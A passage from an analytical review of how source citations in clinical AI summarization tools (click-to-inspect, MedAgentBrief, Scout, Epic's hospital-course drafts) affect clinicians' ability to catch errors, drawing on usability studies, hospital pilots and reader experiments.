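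The most useful evidence for clinical text comes from a study of a different task. In *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues (2025) tried several vector models on sample phrases to find a way to score free-text answers about medical reports. The table shows some of their results for all-mpnet-base-v2 and embeddinggemma-300m-medical, which was trained on medical text.

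| Phrases | Relation | all-mpnet-base-v2 | Medical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No evidence of tumour" / "Evidence of tumour" | Opposite | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| "History of diabetes" / "No history of diabetes" | Opposite | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| "Heart attack" / "Myocardial infarction" | Same | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| "CHF" / "Congestive heart failure" | Same | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| "Renal cell carcinoma" / "RCC" | Same | 0.25 | 0.74 |
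| "Bladder" / "Head-and-neck" | Different | 0.23 | 0.77 |

With all-mpnet-base-v2 and a threshold of 0.70, only the first pair passes, although one phrase denies the tumor and the other reports it. All three pairs with the same meaning fail. The medical model is much better with synonyms and abbreviations, but every pair passes, even the one that compares the bladder with the head and neck. A higher threshold would not fix this, because the two pairs with opposite meanings score highest.

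The researchers picked these short phrases to illustrate problems, so the results can't give an error rate for whole sentences. Some synonyms scored well, such as "liver metastases" and "metastatic lesion in liver" (0.88 with all-mpnet-base-v2). In a full sentence, the words around an abbreviation would often be enough for the search to find the right passage. But hospital notes contain many abbreviations, and click-to-inspect doesn't expand them before it compares sentences. Some true statements will probably count as unverified only because the note uses an abbreviation such as "CHF".

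The program can also separate a negation from what it negates when it divides a note. Many notes contain a heading such as "Denies:" with a list of symptoms below it. If the program cuts the text at line breaks, "chest pain" becomes its own unit, and a summary sentence that wrongly reports chest pain could match it well. This is a good reason to show the match inside the whole note instead of as an isolated snippet, so that a reader who clicks still sees the heading just above the highlighted words.

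### Doses

Numbers are a similar weakness. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, warn that "blood pressure is 120/80 mmHg" and "blood pressure is 180/110 mmHg" are worded almost identically but describe very different patients. They tested 13 vector models on 1,000 questions about finance. A typical question is who owns over 15% of a company, and the model has to place it closer to an answer with 20% than to one with 5%. The models averaged 54% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%. With two-digit whole numbers, the best model reached only 55.2%, and MPNet, the type of model that click-to-inspect uses, got 49.9%.

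This test is harder than matching a dose because the model has to work out which number satisfies a condition. If a note contains both "metoprolol 25 mg" and "metoprolol 50 mg", a summary sentence with 50 mg will probably match the second one better because the wording is identical. That match can mislead the reader, because a discharge summary often lists both the drugs a patient took before admission and the drugs to take at home. If the hospital reduced metoprolol from 50 mg to 25 mg but the draft still says 50 mg, a search for the most similar sentence will tend to find the old dose. The reader clicks, sees 50 mg in the patient's own chart and accepts the error.

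More careful training of the vector models might not be enough, because even people who rate similarity tolerate differences in dose. *MedSTS* (2018), a collection of clinical sentence pairs for training and testing such models, rates similarity from 0 to 5, where 5 means complete equivalence. Its example of a 5 pairs an instruction for 2 puffs of albuterol, an asthma drug, with one for 1 to 2 puffs. That may be a reasonable rating of similarity, but a physician checking a prescription needs to notice the difference.

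Truong and colleagues improved all-mpnet-base-v2 by training it further on negated sentences. Its NevIR score rose from 8.1% to 40.6%, but its average score on general search tasks fell from 43.1 to 35.8. That drop matters for a tool whose first job is to find the right sentence. Spaanderman and colleagues recommend handling negation with explicit rules and fixed categories instead. Another solution is to use similarity only to find the passage. The reader could then judge whether the passage supports the draft, or a separate program built for the task could, such as Abridge's error detector.

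### Statements with several sources, and statements that are missing

Click-to-inspect shows one source sentence for each summary sentence. Parambath and colleagues chose this to keep the screen simple, although they say that a summary sentence can draw on several sentences of the same note. Participants found a single location intuitive and sufficient.

A single link is sufficient for a statement such as "takes metoprolol 25 mg daily". It is less adequate for "the hospital stopped apixaban because of a bleed", which may depend on separate sentences about the bleed, the drug and the reason. The program highlights whichever sentence is most similar to the statement, perhaps "apixaban stopped on admission", which confirms that the drug was stopped but not why. If the hospital in fact stopped it before an operation, the reader would have to go on reading the note to find out, so invented causes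 are easy to miss with a single link.

The same is true of a statement that compares two values, such as "kidney function has improved", or one that covers a whole period, such as "no fever during the stay". No single sentence in the nurses' or doctors' notes would confirm either. A negative statement about a whole stay is especially hard to verify, because one contrary entry anywhere in the record makes it false.

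Linked Evidence works a little better for combined statements because the clinician can highlight each part separately, first "stopped apixaban" and then "because of a bleed". This takes more effort, and the clinician has to notice that the statement has more than one part.

Neither design helps with an omission, because there is no text to click. Abridge also offers a keyword search of the transcript, so a doctor who wonders about blood thinners can type "apixaban" and see whether anyone mentioned it. But the search only helps if the doctor already suspects an omission and someone mentioned the drug during the visit.

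Links from the source to the draft look more promising. In Google's patent, the doctor can click a highlighted phrase in the transcript to see the matching part of the note, so a highlighted phrase without a match would stand out as a possible omission. This works only if the program that picks out important phrases is separate from the one that writes the note. In Google's design, the program also uses the phrases it recognizes to fill in the note, so a phrase it failed to recognize would be missing from both the note and the highlights. The doctor would also have to read the transcript, which few people want to do after a visit they attended.

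Even with these gaps, source links can help clinicians catch many errors. An invented treatment, a reversed symptom or a wrongly expanded abbreviation can be obvious when the draft and its source are side by side, but clinicians may not click the links.

### What 46 clinicians thought of click-to-inspect

Parambath and colleagues tested their design with 46 clinicians, including medical students, residents and senior physicians. Each spent about half an hour on a video call, thinking aloud while reading AI summaries of two synthetic charts. One chart described an emergency visit for an ankle injury, and the other covered several years of outpatient care. Participants could click on as many or as few sentences as they liked. The sessions ran from November 2023 to January 2024, and the paper came out in September 2026.

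Participants liked the tool, giving it an average of 86.25 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-item questionnaire (95% confidence interval 83.96 to 88.54). When asked how likely they were to recommend it, 22 gave a score of 9 or 10, 18 gave a 7 or 8, and six gave a lower score. Several contrasted it with systems that cite a whole document and leave the reader to scroll through it. One participant said that seeing the exact line made it "much easier to trust the summary".

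Readers may trust a summary without catching its errors. The study was not designed to test whether the links improve error detection, and the researchers say it can't show whether they do. They did not measure how long verification took, how accurate it was or whether participants detected unsupported statements. The company had also refined the summaries beforehand with feedback from clinicians, so there may have been few errors to find. Other researchers have run experiments on whether source links help readers catch errors.

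There was no comparison group either, so participants who said that click-to-inspect was faster than ordinary citations were comparing it with their memory of other software. They may also have been more interested in such tools than most, since they answered an email invitation, and fewer than half of the 107 people who expressed interest completed a session. The paper discloses that two of its three authors cofounded Abstractive Health and that all three hold equity in it. They all stood to gain financially from a favorable result, though a conflict of interest doesn't make a usability score wrong.

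The study is reasonable evidence that clinicians can learn this design quickly and find it pleasant to use, which matters because the safety feature is optional.

### How often clinicians open the links

A source link can improve the error detection rate only if clinicians open it, so the share of links they open is one of the most important numbers for this design, but it is hard to find. Parambath and colleagues recorded every session on video but don't report how many sentences participants clicked. The instructions for Linked Evidence contain no usage figures.

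*A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, by Gao, Balu and colleagues, describes a larger deployment at Duke Health of a tool that answers questions about a patient's chart and attaches a citation to each claim. In just over three months at the end of 2025, more than 200 staff members sent it 6,641 queries. The researchers recorded who the users were and what they asked, but don't report how many citations the users opened.

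Users rated the answer, another optional action, in 277 cases, or 4.2% of the total. A rating brings the user no immediate benefit, while checking a source might prevent a mistake, so users could check citations much more often. Still, a rate this low is a reason not to assume that busy clinicians will use a button just because it is there.

The benefit of links depends on how often clinicians open them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that clinicians review drafts with 100 unsupported statements and catch 40 of them without links. If they have links, open the sources for six of the 60 they would have missed, and recognize the error every time, they catch 46. If they open the sources for 30 of the 60, they catch 70, even though the links are equally accurate in both cases. Real clinicians would sometimes open a source and still miss the error.

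Clinicians are unlikely to open every link. At five seconds per sentence, fully checking an average CREOLA note would take almost two and a half minutes, while the emergency physicians in Seoul spent about half a minute on an entire discharge note. Participants in the click-to-inspect study wanted to check only some statements, and clicked on those that were clinically important, unexpected or likely to affect a decision.

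This is a sensible way to spend limited time, and it would probably catch a surprising invention such as a new diagnosis of diabetes. But the reader has to choose which sentences to doubt before seeing the evidence. Metoprolol 50 mg is a common dose of a common drug, so most physicians would see no reason to click on it.

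## Cited hospital summaries at NYU Langone, Stanford and Duke

NYU Langone Health, Stanford Health Care and Duke Health have each published a study of clinicians working with AI text drawn from real hospital records. The tools at all three now attach citations to that text. But no study gave clinicians the same text with and without citations, so the results are for each tool as a whole, and readers have to infer what the citations added.

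| | NYU Langone | Stanford | Duke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations during the study | No | Yes | Yes |
| Comparison | Summaries that physicians wrote | The period before the pilot, for time, mental workload and burnout only | The health record without AI |
| Who judged errors | Physicians who did not know which text came from AI | The physicians who used the drafts | Senior physicians who did not know who had used AI |
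| Error detection rate | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

### NYU Langone tested the drafts before they had citations

The hospital course is the part of a discharge summary that describes the patient's stay. In December 2023, Epic began offering customers a tool that drafts this section inside the health record. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the tool on 100 general medicine admissions lasting four to eight days. At least one author is affiliated with Epic.

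The physicians in this study had no citation links to click, although accounts of the study often mention citations. Small and colleagues describe the citations as an update made after the study, and Becker's Hospital Review also calls them a safeguard that followed it. The results are therefore evidence about how physicians review summaries without that aid.

Ten resident physicians edited the hospital courses. For each patient, a resident had 10 minutes to read the record, without the discharge narrative, and then three minutes to improve each of two versions, one written by the AI and one that physicians had written for that patient. The residents saw the versions in random order and without labels. They aimed to make each one complete, concise, cohesive and free of confabulations, the study's term for erroneous or invented entries.

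Small and colleagues measured the editing with the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one text into another. They divided it by the length of the original or the edited version, whichever was longer. By this measure, residents changed 31.5% of the text in the AI drafts and 44.8% of the text in the physicians' drafts.

Part of that gap arises because the AI drafts were longer, averaging 282 words to the physicians' 226, so the same number of changes is a smaller percentage of an AI draft. The average number of changed characters was 617 for AI drafts and 782 for physicians' drafts, a difference that was not statistically significant.

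The percentage is also a poor measure of errors. Correcting metoprolol from "50 mg" to "25 mg" changes two characters, or about 0.1% of an average AI draft, while rewording one clumsy sentence can change 50. The researchers also estimated how much the edits changed each text's meaning, and got 2.4% for AI drafts and 4.9% for physicians' drafts. But they calculated this from cosine similarity, which can change very little when an edit reverses a negation, such as when a resident corrects "denies chest pain."

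Eight hospitalists, physicians who specialize in hospital care, then compared the edited versions, again without knowing which had started as AI text. Two of them judged each pair, for 200 ratings in all. They found the edited AI versions more complete. On confabulations, they rated the two versions even 129 times, favored the physician's version 52 times and favored the AI version 19 times. In 43 of those 52 ratings, they judged the physician's version only slightly better. The versions didn't differ significantly in conciseness, cohesion or the combined score.

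Some confabulations survived three minutes of editing by a resident. We don't know what share survived, because the hospitalists saw only the edited texts and the researchers did not count the errors in the raw drafts.

Small and colleagues describe the result as the first evidence that AI drafts may lead clinicians short of time to make more documentation errors than they do now. That is a fair reading, but the cause is less clear. They list automation bias as one of several possible causes, including the prompt and the way the tool processed the notes. Automation bias in the strict sense seems a weak explanation because the residents didn't know which text came from a machine, although some may have recognized the style. The AI drafts may simply have contained more errors for the residents to find.

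In *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, a commentary published with the study, Subramanian and Rosner (2025) suggest that residents may have missed subtle errors because they had only 10 minutes to review an unfamiliar patient. A resident who had looked after the patient for a week would probably have caught more. But the residents had the same limits with both kinds of text, so time pressure alone doesn't explain the difference between them. Subramanian and Rosner also note that other recent studies found more confabulations in AI summaries, citing *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), a comparison based on 100 hospital stays at the University of California, San Francisco.

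### Whether citations would have changed the NYU result

Subramanian and Rosner call the linked citations a key feature that would help busy clinicians verify statements. This is plausible, but it is a prediction. The hospitalists attributed many of the confabulations to awkward language and events in the wrong order. A citation doesn't fix awkward language, and it helps with the order of events only if the reader opens two notes and compares their dates.

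The residents would also have had to do the checking within their three minutes of editing time. If a 282-word draft has about 17 sentences and each sentence's source takes five seconds to inspect, checking them all would take nearly half that time.

The errors of sequence had a technical cause that Epic could fix without citations. Earlier models could read only a limited amount of text at once, so the tool first summarized each note. It then combined those summaries into one for each day and described the changes from day to day. It wrote the final draft from these summaries of summaries, which often got the chronology wrong. Small and colleagues report that newer models can read much more text and no longer need this workaround. If NYU Langone's drafts now have fewer errors after editing, the cause could be the newer models rather than the citations.

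William Small, the study's lead author, told Becker's that the health system planned a randomized trial that would turn the tool on for some clinicians and not others, then compare the quality of their notes and the time they spent. NYU Langone does not appear to have published results. The trial could not separate the effect of the citations from that of the drafts, because one group would have both and the other would have neither. Separating them would require a third group that had drafts without citations.

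### How MedAgentBrief writes and cites

Stanford's tool, MedAgentBrief, had citations from the start. Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues (2026), in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, describe how it works:

1. A language model writes a first draft from the admission note and the last progress note, the daily note that a physician writes during the stay.
2. The model goes through the other progress notes in date order and adds important information to the draft. It marks each new statement with a tag for the note it came from, such as "PROG NOTE 7".
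3. The model reviews the summary for unsupported claims and tries to correct them.
4. The software turns each tag into a link to the full note.

The model tags its source while it writes, whereas click-to-inspect searches a known note for the closest sentence afterward. This avoids the trouble with similarity scores, but a language model still writes the tag, which could be wrong. The tag also identifies only a whole note. In the published *Anonymized sample of a MedAgentBrief-generated summary*, a "Show Citations" control reveals the date and text of the source note, beginning with the patient's name and room number. An 11-sentence account of the hospital course has a single citation at the end. A doctor who doubted the seventh sentence would have to read through the note to look for the evidence, and the note might not contain it.

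Tags of this kind could reduce errors both by keeping the model closer to its sources as it writes and by helping a physician catch remaining errors. Only the second effect would help the reviewer, and a low error rate in the drafts does not establish that physicians caught more errors.

Before the pilot, Grolleau and colleagues tested the AI drafts without any reviewer. Senior physicians read the original discharge summaries of 30 past patients and picked three facts from each that a good summary must include, such as a new diagnosis or an essential follow-up visit. Ten language models then checked each AI draft for its three facts. The models' majority result agreed with the majority judgment of seven physicians at least as well as a single physician's judgment did.

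GPT-4o included 48% of the key facts when it wrote the summary from a single prompt. With the MedAgentBrief steps, it included 65%, still omitting about a third. The gain came entirely from the drafting process, because nobody used the citations to check the summaries. Other models did better, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Stanford later used in the pilot.

The models also looked for contradictions of the key facts and found them at rates of 10% to 25%, depending on the system. In one case, physicians had switched a patient from one blood thinner, fondaparinux, to another, apixaban, but the summary presented this as the patient simply starting apixaban. A citation might not have exposed the error, since a note about the switch would confirm that the patient started apixaban. The reader would have to notice the earlier drug in the same note and see why it mattered.

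### Ten weeks at Stanford

The pilot ran from August 1 to October 11, 2025, in a 24-bed unit at Sequoia Hospital in Redwood City. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* reports that each of the unit's 11 hospitalists got a secure email every morning with a draft for each patient, which they could use, edit or ignore. The tool produced 1,274 drafts and covered 384 discharges, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*. Physicians used AI text in 57% of their final summaries.

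They also rated the safety of 100 unedited drafts. They reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two. They judged that 88 had no potential for harm and that one was likely to cause moderate harm. The other 11 fell in the mild range. (Stanford University gives 21 for this group, but the total would then be 110.)

epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) reports that the drafts linked each statement to its source note and that physicians never reported a citation error. This could mean that the citations were accurate. It could also mean that physicians seldom opened them, and the pilot's main results don't include how often they did.

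The low number of hallucinations doesn't show that the citations helped either. Gemini 2.5 Pro may hallucinate little when given the notes, or the checking step may have removed most hallucinations before the email went out. The pilot had no version without citations, so it can't separate these explanations from any help the citations gave.

Citations could have done very little about omissions, the most common error, because an omission leaves no text to click. According to epocrates, many omitted items were events that happened after the tool wrote its overnight draft, laboratory and pathology results stored outside the notes, or details the model had not identified as important. Drafting later or giving the tool access to laboratory data would address the first two more directly.

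The draft that a physician rated as likely to cause moderate harm also had an omission. It correctly recorded that the patient had stopped intravenous antibiotics and started oral ones, but not that the patient had already finished a nine-day course of treatment and was taking the oral drug to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. The next doctor could have concluded that the original infection still needed treatment. The draft would have been misleading even if every sentence had an accurate citation.

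### Why the safety ratings leave out missed errors

According to TechTarget, the pilot paper described the omissions as "identifiable during physician review". This was true by definition, as with the self-reported errors at Davis, because physicians could report only what they noticed.

A physician who missed an error did not report it and, if nothing else was wrong, would have rated the draft as harmless. In an invented example, 40 out of 100 drafts have an omission. Attentive physicians in one unit notice 25 of them, so the reported rate is 25%. Tired physicians in another unit notice only 10, so the reported rate is 10% and the tool looks safer there, even though review works worse.

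Two investigators independently reviewed the antibiotic case because a physician had reported it, and they concluded that it posed no risk. To find errors that physicians missed, independent reviewers would have needed to check a sample of the drafts that physicians had rated as harmless.

Unlike NYU Langone's residents, the hospitalists were treating the patients themselves, which gave them an advantage that varied from case to case. April Liang, a Stanford hospitalist and one of the paper's authors, found the drafts especially helpful for complex patients with long stays whom Liang met shortly before discharge. In one case, Liang had not been fully aware of a patient's anemia until reading the draft, which may well have improved that patient's care. But a physician who learns about an anemia from the draft is poorly placed to notice what the draft left out.

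The 100 rated drafts were not a random sample either. Physicians rated 88 of the 219 drafts they used for a discharge but only 12 of the 165 they did not use. If they tended to ignore the worse drafts, the ratings describe the better ones.

The pilot also shows that physicians' impressions can be far from measurements. Nearly a third of those surveyed thought the tool saved them more than 15 minutes per summary, but the health record's logs showed median savings of three minutes at best, and some physicians took longer than before. Nobody independently measured safety in a similar way.

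Average burnout scores fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4, which may be the pilot's most encouraging result. However, the scores come from ten physicians with no comparison group, and burnout worsened for two of them.

Grolleau and colleagues had earlier proposed a check that depends less on the physician's reading of the draft. The physician would name a few critical facts about the patient, and the panel of language models would report whether the draft included or contradicted them. If the physician named the finished antibiotic course, the check could detect its omission even if the draft read well. It would still miss any fact the physician hadn't thought to name.

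Stanford used MedAgentBrief routinely for another six months and switched it off in April 2026, before the introduction of a similar tool from its health record supplier. The new tool may have a different model and different citations, so the pilot's safety ratings don't automatically apply to it.

### Scout's evidence cards

Scout, the chart-search tool at Duke, has more specific citations. Each one opens a view of the original data, which Gao and colleagues call an evidence card. If the source is a note, the card shows the relevant passage so the reader doesn't have to search the whole document.

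Scout splits a complex question among several programs, one of which might look up laboratory results while another reads notes. Each program passes the unique identifier of every item it retrieves to the final answer, so the card can show what Scout retrieved. Scout can also search medication orders, so for the invented patient on metoprolol, it could cite the order for 25 mg. The identifier proves only that Scout had the item available. Scout could still misread the order or cite one that a doctor had since replaced.

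Gao and colleagues tested Scout in a randomized crossover trial. Senior physicians in seven specialties wrote tasks that resembled their usual work, such as preparing a cancer case for discussion or checking whether a patient's depression had resisted treatment. They chose ten patients for each task. Twenty physicians, nurses and other staff, none of whom knew the patients, each completed ten cases. Half used Scout for the first five cases and the record alone for the rest, and the other half did the reverse.

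The researchers told participants using Scout to verify their work in the tool or in the health record. Participants timed themselves and stopped the clock once they felt comfortable having someone else review the result for further action, so the time with Scout included whatever checking they chose to do. The senior physicians then scored the completed forms from 0 to 10 without knowing who had used Scout.

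| Outcome | Record alone | With Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per case (geometric mean) | 9.67 minutes | 6.03 minutes |
| Perceived workload (0–100, lower is better) | 32.8 | 24.1 |
| Accuracy (0–10) | 8.08 | 8.28 |
| Completeness (0–10) | 7.39 | 8.23 |
| Relevance (0–10) | 8.50 | 8.55 |

Scout cut the time by 37.6% (95% confidence interval 31% to 44%). Accuracy was 0.20 points higher with Scout, but the interval ran from −0.20 to 0.61, so Scout may not have affected accuracy. The result does rule out a loss of half a point, the most the researchers had decided in advance to accept. Completeness improved by 0.84 points, which is consistent with Scout being able to search more of a chart than a person would read in ten minutes.

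This is good evidence that people can finish such tasks faster without a noticeable loss of quality. It is much weaker evidence that they caught Scout's errors. Participants could have submitted accurate forms because they checked the evidence cards carefully, or because Scout's text was already correct.

The scoring was also lenient about outdated medication doses, a dangerous kind of mistake. A form with one or two minor errors could still get 8 points for accuracy, or "very good", and the scoring guide's example of a minor error is a previous medication dose in place of the current one. Listing metoprolol at 50 mg instead of 25 mg might have lowered a participant's score by only a point or two. One physician scored all the forms for each specialty, so the trial can't show whether another physician would have judged the same error more severely.

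Participants rated their own performance slightly worse with Scout, although the senior physicians did not score their forms lower. Gao and colleagues suggest that people feel more certain of information they have found themselves. This doubt could be useful if it led participants to open more evidence cards, but the researchers don't report how many cards participants opened.

A separate check of Scout's output gives a rough idea of how many errors there were to catch. GPT-4.1 compared 70 outputs with the patients' charts and reported 27 hallucinations and 24 inaccuracies. People then reviewed all 187 claims in the outputs for five patients. GPT-4.1 had marked 17 of these claims as unsupported, but the charts supported 11 of them. Two of the other six were correct but lacked the right citation. The remaining four were faulty, or about 2% of all the claims reviewed, though five patients are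 too few for a reliable rate.

The faulty claims included outdated information that a more recent note contradicted. An evidence card would offer little protection against such errors, as with an old metoprolol dose, because it would show a genuine passage that agreed with the claim. The two correct claims lacked proper citations, so a careful reader might waste time on them or delete them.

Gao and colleagues did not check whether these errors reached the forms that participants submitted, so the trial has no error detection rate. It also had no group that used Scout without citations, so it cannot show how citations affected speed or accuracy. Participants without citations might have worked faster by skipping the checks, or slower by searching the chart for each doubtful claim.

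## Do source links help readers catch errors?

None of the three hospital studies gave readers the same text with and without source links. Several experiments outside hospitals came closer to this comparison, but their readers were patients, students and online survey panelists, not clinicians. The results range from a very large benefit to no detectable benefit, and much of that variation probably depends on whether readers looked at the source.

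### Patients reading notes beside GPT-4 summaries

*Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) tested links between a medical note and a plain-language summary of it. The summary is on the left and the note on the right. Light blue marks the claims in the summary that have a link. When the reader hovers over one, the claim and the matching passage in the note both turn a deeper blue. A link can start from a few words instead of a whole sentence.

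An unsupported statement may lack the light blue marking because the program found nothing in the note to link it to, or its link may lead to a passage that contradicts it. In one example from the paper, the summary reported extra tests to monitor the patient's blood pressure, but the link led to a line describing the hypertension as stable, with an instruction to continue as before.

The links also work from the note to the summary. Holding down the Option key highlights every passage in the note that has a counterpart in the summary. For the invented patient, a line about the stopped apixaban would stay unhighlighted, so this is one of the few link designs that could reveal an omission, though the experiment did not test omissions. The design suits the notes in this project, which typically had about 300 words. In a hospital chart, nearly everything would stay unhighlighted, because a summary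 leaves out most of a chart on purpose.

GPT-4 wrote the summary, divided it into small claims, and linked each claim to a passage in the note. As with click-to-inspect, it looked for sources only after writing the summary. Clinical informatics fellows checked 159 links from ten notes and found 129 (81%) completely correct. Another 18 joined text with slightly different meanings, such as "sore throat and cough" and "rhinopharyngitis", a condition that often but not always causes both. The other 12 were wrong, mostly because of hallucinations in the summary, so the links were least reliable for hallucinated claims, which readers most need to check.

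Twenty-one people took part by video call, 16 of them from a patient and family advisory council, and the analysis covers the 20 who finished. Each participant answered four questions about summaries in which GPT-4 had made real errors, two with links and two without, and then four similar questions about summaries that experts had verified. Each question had five options, and participants had to select all the correct ones and no others, so a random guess had a 1 in 32 chance of being right.

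| | Without links | With links |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, summaries with errors | 12.5% | 70% |
| Correct answers, verified summaries | 75% | 90% |
| Average time per question, summaries with errors | 2.9 minutes | 1.8 minutes |

The gain on verified summaries was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), but the gain on faulty summaries was. Twenty people answered two questions about faulty summaries under each condition, and correct answers rose from five out of 40 to 28 out of 40, a difference that is hard to dismiss even in a sample this small. The test treated those answers as independent, although each person gave several, so the result is less certain than its tiny p-value suggests. A stricter test would probably still find a difference.

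Readers without links had the whole note but still got seven out of eight questions wrong. They were about as confident as readers with links and found the questions no harder, so they had little sense that they were making mistakes.

### Why 70% is not an error detection rate

The questions pointed readers to the errors. Someone answering a question about blood pressure tests knows which line of the note to look for, but a clinician signing a draft has no such hint. The experiment measured whether readers could get the facts right once they had a reason to look them up. Some may have answered correctly from the note without noticing that the summary was wrong.

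In the last part of each session, which was closer to ordinary reading, participants spent five to ten minutes with one of their own medical notes and no set questions. Some tried every link, but the paper describes only two as using links mainly to check whether the summary was true. Others used them to find their way around the note or understand its jargon. All 20 agreed that they would use the interface for their notes in future, which suggests that it is useful as a reading aid but doesn't show that they would find errors with it.

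The result is also less applicable to clinicians because these readers needed help with jargon. One note recorded "II/VI SEM at apex", which the summary rendered as an abnormal heart sound. The link served partly as a translation, which a physician wouldn't need.

Kambhamettu and colleagues present their study as a usability test of a simple design, and it is best read as an early result. It included four faulty summaries, all from a model now several generations old. *Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from an overlapping team, gave readers a less directed task. Twenty people, nearly all graduate students, revised a paragraph from an AI answer to a scientific question as if they were about to share it with a colleague.

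In the new tool, the reader clicks a sentence to divide it into claims, then clicks a claim to see excerpts from the cited papers. Excerpts that directly support the claim are marked in black, and those that directly contradict it are marked in red. Another click opens the paper at the excerpt. For comparison, the same people revised another answer using ordinary citations and two commercial tools, one that answered questions about the papers and one that summarized them in a table.

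With the new tool, participants opened an average of 4.5 papers per task instead of 1.3, and the median visit lasted 103 seconds instead of 57. An outside judge who didn't know which tool participants had used gave the texts revised with the new tool an average grade of 3.65 out of 5, compared with 2.35 for the others.

The effect on errors is much less clear. Readers can consult three times as many sources and use them mostly to add detail, and only about 7% of the facts that participants inserted were corrections. All of the corrections came from people using the new tool, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had not seeded any errors, so we don't know how many each reader could have found.

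In a sample of 40 of the tool's excerpts, the researchers judged just over half relevant to the claim. Even so, nobody added a false fact while using the tool, whereas five people did with the comparison tools. Readers seem able to ignore an irrelevant excerpt when they can see it, at least if they know the subject. Most of these participants had taken a course in AI, which was the subject of both answers.

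### Passages, whole articles and explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency CSIRO, controlled the number of errors. They recruited 162 people online to judge answers extracted from three articles about threatened animals. Each article came with five answers, such as the location of the study and its main finding. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. The researchers had asked a language model for plausible but incorrect answers, so an article about a bird in Scotland might come with the location "Alberta, Canada".

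A button next to each answer opened the evidence, which was different for each of three groups of 54 people:

- One group got the full article as a PDF, which they could search.
- Another got three paragraphs from the article, which a standard search formula had selected for the words they shared with the answer.
- The last group got a language model's explanation of the answer and could not see the article.

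| | Full article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per correct judgment | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Correct judgments | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted as correct | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI that extracted the answers (1–7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers rejected (calculated) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

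Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but accuracy does not measure error detection. A person who accepted every answer without reading anything would have been right about 70% of the time. The problem is worse in a real AI draft. With the CREOLA rate of 1.47% unsupported sentences, a doctor who accepted everything would judge about 98.5% of the sentences correctly and catch no unsupported ones.

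The last two rows of the table follow from the rows for correct judgments and accepted answers. Let d be the share of wrong answers that readers caught and c the share of right answers that they accepted. If 30% of the answers were wrong, then

accuracy = 0.7c + 0.3d

acceptance = 0.7c + 0.3(1 − d)

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes c and gives

d = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) / 0.6

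For the explanation group, this is (0.808 − 0.865 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 0.40. These figures are approximate because they are calculated from rounded averages. The study's own analysis confirms that people with explanations caught significantly fewer errors than people with passages or the full article. The gap between 74% and 81% could be due to chance.

The passages saved readers nearly 13 seconds per judgment with no visible loss of error detection, but readers who had them rejected more correct answers. If a clinician rejected 16% of the correct sentences in an average CREOLA note, the note would lose four or five true sentences. A clinician who knew the patient would presumably be less suspicious than someone judging an article about an unfamiliar subject, such as birds.

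The poor result for explanations needs careful interpretation because the researchers had instructed the model to justify each answer, right or wrong. It sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong anyway, but it must often have justified the error. Participants had read that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. The experiment is therefore good evidence against having a model justify a draft to its reviewer, but much weaker evidence about a program designed to look for faults.

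Participants trusted the explanations no more than the passages or the full article, but their trust in the AI that had extracted the answers rose. A designer who asked users only whether they trusted the evidence would have missed this increase.

For short facts such as a location, the three groups were about equally accurate. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with explanations. They were also somewhat more accurate than those with passages, but not significantly so after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.08). This is consistent with single links working poorly for statements that combine several facts.

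Source passages would probably help readers less when the source is a patient's chart. Most of the wrong answers in this experiment were made up, so a search for "Alberta" would return three paragraphs that didn't mention Alberta, and the mismatch would be obvious. A chart may contain the wrong answer, such as an outdated dose of metoprolol, so a passage from it could appear to confirm the error.

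In the groups with passages and explanations, Irons and colleagues also excluded an article if the participant had opened the evidence for fewer than four of its five answers. They replaced any participant who had two or more articles excluded. This is a sensible way to compare kinds of evidence, but it means the 81% describes readers who opened the evidence for most answers.

### Citations that had nothing to do with the answer

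Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) studied readers who could choose whether to check citations in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. In the study, 303 people typed in ten questions of their own, ChatGPT answered in up to three sentences, and the participants rated each answer's trustworthiness from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, and others saw one or five. Some of those with citations got links to web pages that a search had found for the answer, while the rest got links to pages from other people's questions.

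Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant, so a single citation seems to produce most of the increase in trust.

The paper is best known for the claim that citations raised trust even when they were random, but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. In the researchers' statistical model, citations added 0.39 points to trust on a ten-point scale, and making them random took away 0.27. Random citations therefore produced a net gain of about 0.13 points, and the paper reports no separate test of whether that gain could be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that citations made answers seem a little more trustworthy, and that relevant citations raised trust more than random ones.

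Participants rarely checked citations. They moved the mouse over a citation, which displayed its web address, in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had at least one (9.8%). This was a weak check, since the address doesn't show what the source contains. Participants with five citations were more likely to check at least once than those with one (59 of 101 compared with 24 of 96).

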